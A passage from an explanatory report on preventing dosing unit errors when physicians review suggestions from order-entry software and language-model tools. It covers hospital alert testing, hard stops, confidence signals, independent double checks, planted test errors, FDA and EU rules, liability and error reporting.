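The range check also misses wrong doses that fall within the range. If a physician meant 500 mg of the illustrative drug but ordered the daily total of 1,000 mg as a single dose, the order would be exactly at the maximum and step 5 would accept it. Step 7 would catch the error only if the drug's daily limit was below 2,000 mg. Narrower limits would catch more of these errors but also interrupt more correct orders.

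Prescribing systems in clinical use can miss even large errors. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Electronic patient records pose risk to safety, watchdog warns* reports that the prescribing system did not identify the four-year-old's tenfold dalteparin overdose as an error.

### How many dangerous orders hospital systems flag

American hospitals can test their software with fictitious patients, mainly through a test run by the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that publishes hospital safety ratings. A hospital enters 10 to 14 of these patients in its own system, and a prescriber orders dangerous drugs for them and records any warnings. The score is the share of those orders that produced an appropriate alert, excluding any that the prescriber could not enter in the system.

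*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* used this test and found that hospitals' systems flagged 54 percent of potential medication problems in 2009 and 66 percent in 2018, according to the University of Utah. Hospitals took the test voluntarily, so systems at other hospitals may have performed worse. In a separate study of 41 children's hospitals, systems flagged 62 percent of problems on average, with a range from 23 to 91 percent (Becker's Hospital Review's *Study finds high variance of errors in pediatric CPOE systems*). Dosing limits were among the problems those systems flagged most often.

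TechTarget reports that 66 percent of hospitals met Leapfrog's order entry standard in 2018 and 90 percent in 2025. According to Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), adult and general hospitals must enter at least 85 percent of inpatient medication orders by computer and flag at least 60 percent of common, serious prescribing errors. This standard is modest, since a hospital can meet it even if its software misses 40 percent of these errors.

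England has a similar test called ePRaSE. According to Health Tech Digital's *ePRaSE recognised in latest HSSIB investigation as key tool*, 107 organizations completed the latest round, and those that had taken the test before tended to improve.

Much of the weakness seems to come from how hospitals set up their software. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) tested Medi-Span, a commercial drug database that supplies the limits and alerts for many order entry systems. In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, they compared the product's score with every alert switched on against the scores of hospitals that used it in 2018.

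| Type of dangerous order | Medi-Span with all alerts on | Hospitals' average in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Single dose too high | 100% | 80.6% |
| Daily dose too high | 100% | 80.4% |
| Wrong for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Wrong for the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |
| Potentially fatal | 100% | 81.2% |
| All orders tested | 94% | 65.7% |

For both types of dose, some hospitals flagged every dangerous order and others flagged none. The brand of electronic record system explained about 0.1 percent of the variation in overall scores, so switching brands would probably not have helped much. Hospitals did much better than the original product at flagging wrong routes, so local changes weren't always harmful.

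Medi-Span belongs to Wolters Kluwer, and two of the company's employees are among the authors. It also isn't surprising that the product does well with every alert switched on, because the test contains dangerous orders and a system that warned about every prescription would do very well. A hospital that switched on every alert would have to deal with alert fatigue. Co and colleagues used data from before 2020 and put recent overall scores at about 75 percent.

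A simulation also can't show how prescribers respond to alerts. Staff dismissed two warnings before the Septra overdose, and both would have counted as successes in this test.

### Whether fewer wrong doses reach the order

The most direct study of dose range checking found almost no difference in overdosing errors. Neame, Moss and colleagues (*The impact of paediatric dose range checking software*) examined prescriptions at a children's hospital in Liverpool before and after it added the software to its existing prescribing system. Overdosing errors occurred in 12 of 847 prescriptions (1.4 percent) before and 9 of 684 (1.3 percent) after.

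With only 21 errors, the study could have missed even a halving of the rate. The incidents staff reported became less severe after the change, which would make sense if the software mainly stopped the largest overdoses. But staff reported only 60 incidents, and they decide which ones to report. Prescribers thought the software was beneficial, and Neame and colleagues found no sign that it was unsafe.

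A large Australian trial tested a whole electronic system for pediatric prescribing rather than a dose check alone. Eight groups of wards switched from paper in a random order, and the researchers reviewed 35,260 medication orders. In the first 70 days, the overall error rate did not change significantly, but potentially harmful errors rose by 62 percent. Staff were still learning the system, and some drugs remained on paper charts.

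A year later, the overall error rate was 36 percent lower than on paper. The rate of wrong-dose errors was 21 percent lower in the researchers' statistical model, but only a tenth lower in the raw data. By then no wards still used paper for comparison, so other changes at the hospital could account for some of the improvement. Potentially harmful errors had returned to about their original level. A hospital that installs new dose checks should therefore expect a risky first few months and can't judge the system fairly until they are over.

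### Hard stops

A hard stop is the safeguard most likely to work on a prescriber who isn't paying attention or has already dismissed dozens of soft alerts that day. Howlett and colleagues describe a system with a soft limit that changed the color of the field and a hard limit that prevented the prescriber from completing the order.

ISMP proposed a hard stop for zinc in children's parenteral nutrition and gave 250 mcg/kg as an example limit. That limit would have blocked the thousandfold order in 2019. The intended dose was about 58 mcg/kg for a typical two-year-old, so the limit would also have blocked a tenfold error (583 mcg/kg) but not a fourfold one (233 mcg/kg).

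A lower limit would catch the fourfold error but could block doses that some patients need. Even 250 mcg/kg is too low for premature babies, who commonly receive about 400 mcg/kg of zinc a day, so hospitals need a different limit for the smallest patients. A single hard stop for all children would interrupt the neonatal unit every day, and staff would soon find a way around it.

Prescribers find ways around limits. In the study by Walsh and colleagues, some ordered a drug twice to get past a restriction, and the freeform orders in Ireland offered another way around limits. A hard stop that leads prescribers to use an unchecked order can leave the patient less safe than a soft alert would.

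Badly chosen limits can also cause the errors they are meant to prevent. At the Irish hospital, a setting for the number of decimal places stopped a prescriber from entering the correct diazoxide dose of 7.75 mg. The hospital also had to widen the permitted range for dinoprostone, which doctors use in newborns with certain heart defects.

Delay is harder to measure. If only a pharmacist can release a blocked order, the patient waits until one is available. The Irish unit had no pharmacy service at weekends. A wait that may not matter for a vitamin could matter a great deal for a drug that a child needs during a cardiac arrest. Emergency orders need a faster route, such as release by a second clinician at the bedside.

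These drawbacks depend on how often a hard stop blocks a correct order. According to TechTarget's report on a research review, one study attributed clinicians' acceptance of its hard stops to how rarely they appeared. The review also warned that a lack of user testing makes unintended consequences more likely.

Hard stops can be rare and still block most of the unit errors they are meant to prevent. Some patients may need 1,500 mg of the illustrative drug despite the usual maximum, so a soft alert suits those orders. No patient needs 500,000 mg, and even a hard stop at ten times the maximum would block that order without interrupting any plausible treatment. However, it would let through the tenfold overdose of 5 g, which is only five times the maximum. Hospitals can choose a threshold for each drug by counting how many correct past orders it would have blocked. ECRI recommends regularly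 reviewing the alerts that staff override, which would also show where a limit is too strict.

### Showing the dose in other forms

Once the software has a structured dose, it can show that dose in the forms that pharmacists, nurses and patients will see. The table uses 500 mg tablets, a 100 mg/mL liquid and a 50 kg patient.

| Order | Tablets | Liquid | Per kilogram | Compared with the usual dose |
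|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mg | 1 | 5 mL | 10 mg/kg | The same |
| 5 g | 10 | 50 mL | 100 mg/kg | 10 times |
| 500 g | 1,000 | 5,000 mL | 10,000 mg/kg | 1,000 times |
| 500 mcg | 0.001 | 0.005 mL | 0.01 mg/kg | 1/1,000 |

Software can make unit errors easier to notice by also showing the dose as a number of tablets and comparing it with the usual dose. "500 g" and "500 mg" differ by one letter, but for a 500 mg tablet they convert to "1,000 tablets" and "1 tablet", which are hard to confuse. The comparison with the usual dose helps most with an infusion, whose volume may look normal even when the dose is wrong, or with a drug the physician rarely prescribes. It also reveals an underdose, which a check against the maximum alone would miss. The original number and unit should stay on the screen, because someone who doesn't know the tablet's strength can't tell the dose from "1 tablet".

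None of the studies discussed here measured how many unit errors this display would prevent. With it, the resident in the Septra case would have seen an order for 38½ tablets before she signed it. The nurse who did see that quantity thought it looked high.

If the patient's weight is wrong, the display will be wrong too. For the 20 kg child whose weight someone entered as 44 kg, the software would show 6.6 mL of liquid, 15 mg/kg and a normal dose for that weight. Showing the patient's age and the weight in both units next to the dose would give people another way to catch the error. A parent may not know whether 660 mg is too much, but would probably notice if the screen listed their 44 lb six-year-old as weighing 97 lb.

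## How to make physician review a real check

Software limits miss some wrong doses, such as a daily total that someone orders as a single dose. A physician's signature is a check on such a dose only if the physician compares the suggestion with something else, such as a remembered dose, a reference or another person's calculation. Hospitals and developers can change the review to make that comparison more likely. In the table, the training hours come from two trials in Pakistan. The other times are rough guesses for a physician who gets 40 suggestions a day.

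| Change to the review | What it adds | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected dose first | The physician's own answer | 10 seconds per order, or about 7 minutes a day |
| Source passage beside the dose | The text of the drug reference | 5 seconds per order, or about 3 minutes a day |
| Confidence signal | An estimate of how likely the suggestion is to be right | 1 or 2 seconds per order, plus the extra checks it prompts |
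| Second entry | The same physician's dose, typed again | 10 seconds per high-risk order |
| Independent double check | Another person's calculation | 5 minutes of that person's time per high-risk order |
| Training | Knowledge of how the tool fails | 10 to 20 hours per physician |
| Planted test errors | A measure of how many errors reviewers catch | A few seconds per planted error, plus the work of running the test |

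### Stating a dose before seeing the suggestion

In a commit-first design, the tool hides its suggestion until the physician has entered an expected dose. For the illustrative drug, the physician types 500, picks mg from a menu that has no default, and then sees the tool's 500 g. The software converts both doses to the same unit and shows that the suggestion is 1,000 times the physician's dose, so the physician doesn't have to notice a missing "m" to catch the error.

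A physician who doesn't know the drug could enter a range. Even "100 mg to 2 g" would catch an order for 500 g, although it would miss a twofold error. Looking up the dose is better than guessing, but a physician who has just found it in a reference may no longer need the tool's suggestion. Commit-first review therefore works best for drugs the physician knows fairly well, but physicians often ask AI about drugs they know less well.

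Committing to an answer also doesn't stop people from abandoning it. The radiology residents who reassessed mammograms had already given their own ratings, and trust in the AI still led them to change some. They might have deferred even more if they had seen the AI's output from the start.

The software could require the physician to check the reference whenever their dose and the suggested dose differ by more than a factor of two. That would also help when the tool is right and the physician is wrong. Without a rule like this, a hurried physician could type any number to reveal the suggestion and then accept it.

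### Putting the source beside the dose

Checking a dose takes less effort when the drug reference is already on the screen. Next to "500 g", the tool could show the line that gives a usual dose of 500 mg and a maximum of 1,000 mg.

Ordinary software should copy that line exactly, along with its unit, route and age group. If a language model retypes or summarizes the passage, it can repeat its error there. An exact copy would also expose when the model has the right source but departs from it, as GPT-5-Chat often did with the potassium guideline.

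The source passage won't expose the error if the tool has retrieved the wrong passage. Suppose the tool finds the rule for injections, 1 mg/kg, and recommends 50 mg by mouth for a 50 kg patient. The dose matches the passage, which could make the physician more confident in a dose that is a tenth of the right one. The physician can notice the mistake only if the word "injection" appears beside the rule.

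A reference passage tied to the order would prevent physicians from looking up the wrong drug, as students probably did in the electronic prescribing experiment. But physicians can still skim past the right information when it is in front of them, especially if the tool surrounds it with several paragraphs of explanation. A single line giving the maximum dose would probably be more useful.

### Reminders and colored lights

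A confidence signal is meant to direct the physician's attention to the suggestions that need it most. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Lahore had earlier found that wrong recommendations lowered AI-trained physicians' scores. They tested such a signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. They randomly assigned 72 physicians to two groups and gave them six written cases. All the physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

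The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, as a reminder that it is sometimes wrong, and a rating of the particular recommendation as a number and a colored light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. The trial's registry entry explains the colors:

- Red meant that the average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
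- Orange meant that it was at or above that level but below 100 percent.
- Green meant 100 percent, and the physician still saw a standard warning.

Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the reminder and the lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be large or barely noticeable. Because the earlier trial used different cases and a different model, comparing the two trials can't show how much of the loss from wrong recommendations the signals recovered.

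The physicians saw the reminder and the lights together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The trial also had no group working without AI. The registry entry lists a planned enrollment of 50. If the researchers added physicians after seeing early data, the result would be weaker evidence, but nothing suggests that they did.

A more serious problem for everyday use is that the researchers planted the errors. Three other models may easily disagree with a planted mistake but be less likely to disagree with one that ChatGPT makes by itself, since language models learn from much of the same text. The cases also tested diagnosis. Half the recommendations in them were wrong, whereas a physician in everyday use might see a green light on almost every dose for a month and stop looking at the lights.

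### Why confidence has to fall when the model is wrong

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool makes 40,000 suggestions and gets the unit wrong in 20 of them, and that physicians recognize the error whenever they check. At first they check half the suggestions at random and catch 10 errors. The developer then adds a signal that shows red for 2,000 suggestions and green for the rest. Physicians now check every red suggestion but only a fifth of the green ones.

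| How the signal relates to unit errors | Errors shown in red | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | None | 10 of 20 |
| Usually less confident when wrong | 16 | About 17 of 20 |
| Equally confident when right or wrong | 1 | About 5 of 20 |
| Always confident when wrong | 0 | 4 of 20 |

With the signal, physicians make 9,600 checks instead of 20,000. They still catch more errors than before if the model is usually less confident when it is wrong. But if its confidence is unrelated to its errors, they catch half as many as before, because they now skip checks when the light is green.

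GPT-5-Chat rated its confidence as high in every response about potassium, so a traffic-light indicator based on that rating would always have shown green. Checking whether a model gives the same answer when asked several times may not work much better, since GPT-5.6-terra's answers in DoseBench were consistent even though many were wrong. Comparing answers from different models should help when their errors differ, but not when they are all given the same incorrect patient weight.

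The signal also has to apply to the dose. A model may be rightly 98 percent confident that the patient needs this drug and still write "g" instead of "mg". Before a hospital relies on a signal, the developer should show how often the light was red when the unit was wrong. Comparing the dose with the maximum is a more reliable way to catch a thousandfold error than any confidence rating, and the software can do it without a language model.

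### Second entries and independent double checks

Entering a dose twice catches typing errors, and would probably have caught many of the copying mistakes students made in the electronic prescribing experiment. But a physician copying "500 g" from a tool will enter the same error both times. A second entry helps catch a wrong suggestion only if the physician works from the original source instead of the screen.

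An independent double check uses another person, who works out the dose without first seeing the answer. For a high-risk order, it could go like this:

1. The second person gets the drug, the reason for it and the patient's details, but not the dose.
2. They read the weight from the scale or the original measurement, find the rule in the reference and calculate the dose with its unit.
3. The software compares the two doses after both people have entered them.
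4. If the doses differ, both people go back to the sources before anyone releases the order.

Many hospital double checks do not include a recalculation. If the second pharmacist who looked at the 72 kg teenager's nutrition bag had recalculated its contents, the low totals would have stood out.

Obtaining the patient's weight independently matters as much as keeping the first result from the second checker, because two people who take the weight from the same chart will share any error in it. The two people also need to judge independently. If a junior nurse calculates a different dose from a senior physician and assumes that the physician must be right, the second calculation provides no check.

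Double-checking all 40 suggestions at 5 minutes each would take more than three hours a day, so hospitals have to save double checks for orders where an error could kill and where the software can't do the comparison well, such as infusions for newborns. If a calculator can check the arithmetic, the second person's time is better spent checking the weight, the units and the choice of rule.

### Training

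Twenty hours of AI training did not fully protect physicians in the first Lahore trial from wrong recommendations. In the second trial, all physicians were required to have at least 10 hours of training, but those who saw the signals did better than those who didn't, so training evidently left room for improvement. Neither trial had an untrained group, so they can't show how much training helps.

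Practice catching the errors a tool makes probably helps physicians more than general warnings about automation bias. A useful exercise would mix correct orders with thousandfold, tenfold and per-kilogram errors, including some underdoses, and then show physicians which errors they had approved. This would take one hour rather than 20 hours, but the effect may wear off over months in which the tool is nearly always right.

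### Planting errors to measure review

A hospital can test whether physicians catch unit errors by planting some and counting how many the reviewers reject. At a rate of one in 2,000 suggestions, real errors are too rare to show this, and nobody would know about the ones physicians missed. Airport security tests its screeners the same way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

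Suppose a hospital has 50 physicians who each review 40 suggestions a day, and it plants a unit error in one of every 200 suggestions. Each physician sees a planted error about once every five working days, and the hospital collects 100 results in two weeks. If physicians catch 75 of the 100 errors, the true catch rate is probably between 65 and 83 percent. If they catch 15 of only 20, the true rate could be between 51 and 91 percent.

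The hospital should also count false alarms, since a physician who rejected every suggestion would catch every planted error. It should record results separately by size of error and form of drug. An overall detection rate of 75 percent could hide that physicians catch every order for 1,000 tablets but miss half the tenfold errors in infusions.

Planting errors may improve the review as well as measure it. In this example, a physician would see ten planted errors for every real one. At 30 seconds a check, they would see a wrong unit about every hour and a half on average, instead of every 17 hours or just under. Immediate feedback would also show physicians which errors they had missed, which normal work seldom does.

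A wrong order planted as a test could reach a patient, so the software must cancel it as soon as the physician signs and then show the correct dose. The test should also exclude emergencies. Using fictional patients in a training system is safer, but physicians know they are being tested and may pay more attention. A hospital can also use the training system to send the same wrong orders to pharmacists and nurses and see whether they catch the errors that physicians miss.

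Hospitals should not use the results to punish individuals. If physicians expect punishment, they may slow down for obvious tests, share the answers or refuse to take part. A low catch rate across the hospital is mainly a reason to change the software or give physicians more time.

### What American regulators assume about review

American law depends heavily on the physician's review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device, so its makers don't need FDA clearance. On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance with a revised interpretation of that law, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The current version of the FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is dated January 29 and includes a minor correction.

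According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software has to meet four criteria to stay outside device regulation:

- It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a treatment guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision or gives that person recommendations.
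- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The guidance discusses automation bias, including errors of commission and omission, and warns that it increases in urgent situations, when people don't have time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the last criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. A dose for a cardiac arrest presumably does, but an antibiotic needed within the hour is harder to classify.

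Under the 2026 revision, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for software that gives a single answer, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* lists this relaxation among the three main changes. A single answer is convenient, but it gives the physician nothing to compare. In a list that also included "500 mg", a mistaken "500 g" would at least look odd.

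To support independent review, FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software works, how they tested it and what information it needs. It also recommends that the output identify missing or unexpected data. This could prevent some unit errors, since a tool that displayed "weight 110, no unit" would warn the physician before calculating a dose. These are recommendations, so developers can choose another approach.

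The weakness is that physicians may not review a suggestion even when they can. A tool that shows "500 g" beside a maximum of 1,000 mg gives the physician everything needed to reject the dose. It could satisfy the last criterion even if most physicians signed without reading the second number. FDA says that developers may sometimes need usability tests, and a test with planted unit errors would show whether physicians catch them. Requiring one for every reference tool would cost money and delay useful products, but it seems reasonable to start with dosing tools.

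Covington also notes that the revision does not discuss AI, which FDA has begun to address separately. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026) describes an approach in which requirements would depend on how clinically significant a device's task is and how independently the device acts. Developers would put a device through a "competency assessment", loosely modeled on physician training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use.

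FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper and does not change policy. MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that FDA plans to draft guidance on the subject over the coming year. For now, physicians are using language models for treatment decisions while the agency works out how it would test them.

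### When the European rule applies

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias and requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of it. The Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health-law center at Harvard, explains that the Act generally treats AI in medical devices as high-risk by default.

Article 14 does not yet apply to those devices. It was due to apply from August 2, 2027, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed it. The new date for AI in regulated products is August 2, 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists medical devices among those products.

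The amending law also weakened a duty that already applies to hospitals. Developers and organizations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about it, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. A hospital can therefore comply by offering a course, even if its physicians get no better at catching wrong doses.

Article 14 might never apply to medical devices in its present form. The amending law lets the European Commission limit the AI Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has also proposed a reform that would make AI medical devices subject only to device law. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, expects the Commission to carry over many of the AI Act's requirements, which include human oversight.

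An expert named Gilbert told Medical Device Network that it was uncertain how, when or even whether device law would incorporate all those requirements. He said the one on human oversight was "completely needed". The European Parliament's public health committee has since approved its version of the reform, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, but the reform is not yet law.

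Even if Article 14 takes effect as written, awareness is a modest goal. A developer might try to meet it with a permanent notice that AI can make mistakes, which physicians would soon ignore as they ignore irrelevant alerts. The physicians in Lahore already knew that AI could be wrong and needed to know which recommendation was wrong.

### Who should be responsible

If a patient receives a thousandfold overdose that a tool suggested and a physician approved, the physician, the hospital and the developer all had a chance to prevent it.

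The case for holding physicians responsible is that they know the patient, have the authority to reject the dose and can compare 500 g with the maximum in seconds. Responsibility also gives them a reason to check, and they might check even less if they could blame the tool. The American exemption fits this view because it is based on the assumption that professionals rely on their own judgment.

But physicians don't choose the template, set the dose limits or decide how many patients they see in a day. They are also blamed too rarely for blame to change how they review the 40th suggestion of the afternoon. A pharmacist may correct a unit error that a physician missed, and the physician may never hear about it.

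Hospitals do control those conditions. The hospital in the Illinois sodium case, which had left its compounding machine's alerts off, settled for $8.25 million. Nevada's pharmacy board fined the Las Vegas hospital as well as its pharmacists. However, a hospital can't see inside a company's model or test every drug after each update, and a small clinic can hardly test the model at all.

The developer can correct an error for every hospital at once, and only the developer can see how the tool performs across all of them. It could also make the tool show a warning whenever it displays a dose above the drug's maximum. But a developer can't see the patient and doesn't control what the hospital changes or how the physician uses the answer. If courts held developers liable for every bad outcome, some might withdraw dosing advice that prevents more errors than it causes.

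It makes most sense to divide responsibility among the developer, the hospital and the physician according to what each could have prevented. In the illustrative order, the developer should answer for releasing a tool that could recommend 500 g of a tablet without checking the unit. The hospital should answer for a missing dose limit or for expecting physicians to review orders in a few seconds. The physician should answer for signing a dose that they had the time and information to reject. The hospital cases above concern pharmacies and compounding machines, so they do not establish how a court would divide the blame when a language model suggested the dose.

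### Reporting unit errors

Nobody can divide responsibility for a unit error, or fix the tool, without knowing where the wrong unit came from. In late August 2026, ECRI, the American patient-safety nonprofit that owns ISMP, extended its Problem Reporting Network to errors involving AI, including wrong outputs that never reached a patient. The network is free and confidential and has collected reports about medical technology since 1972. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found and can warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

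ECRI says that no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools give wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients. It surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for safety, quality or compliance. Over the previous year, 31 percent had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34 percent had not and 35 percent were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to give a rate for hospitals in general, but the number of unsure answers suggests that many organizations have no good way to detect AI errors.

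A new reporting channel won't remove the reasons people don't report errors. ECRI attributes underreporting to complicated reporting systems and to workplaces where staff don't feel safe raising concerns, according to TechTarget (2026). A physician who has approved a 500 g dose has an obvious reason to keep quiet, particularly if a pharmacist caught the error and no one was hurt.

The report also has to contain more detail than "wrong dose". The table shows what it should include, using the illustrative order and an invented account of what happened.

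| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended dose, with unit and basis | 500 mg per dose, twice a day |
| Tool's suggestion, copied exactly | 500 g by mouth twice a day |
| Dose in the signed order | 500 g per dose |
| Dose the patient received | None |
| Product and strength | 500 mg tablets |
| Patient's weight, with unit and source | 50 kg, from the ward scale |
| Tool, version and time | The version in use when the physician asked |
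| Question and retrieved passages | The full text of both |
| Where the unit first went wrong | The tool's reasoning had 500 mg, but its final order had 500 g |
| Warnings and responses | No warning, because the drug had no stored limit |
| Who noticed, and how | The pharmacist, from the number of tablets |

A record of the tool's exact suggestion shows whether the tool made the error or the physician introduced it while copying. The record should also include the model's version and the full question, because a language model may give a different answer the next day, and the developer may have replaced it by the time anyone investigates.

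Few people will fill in 11 fields by hand at the end of a shift. When a pharmacist changes a dose, the order entry system should save most of the fields automatically and ask only for the intended dose and how they noticed the problem. It could also count all the suggestions the tool made that month, because ten reports of wrong units in 1,000 suggestions is a much higher rate than ten in a million.
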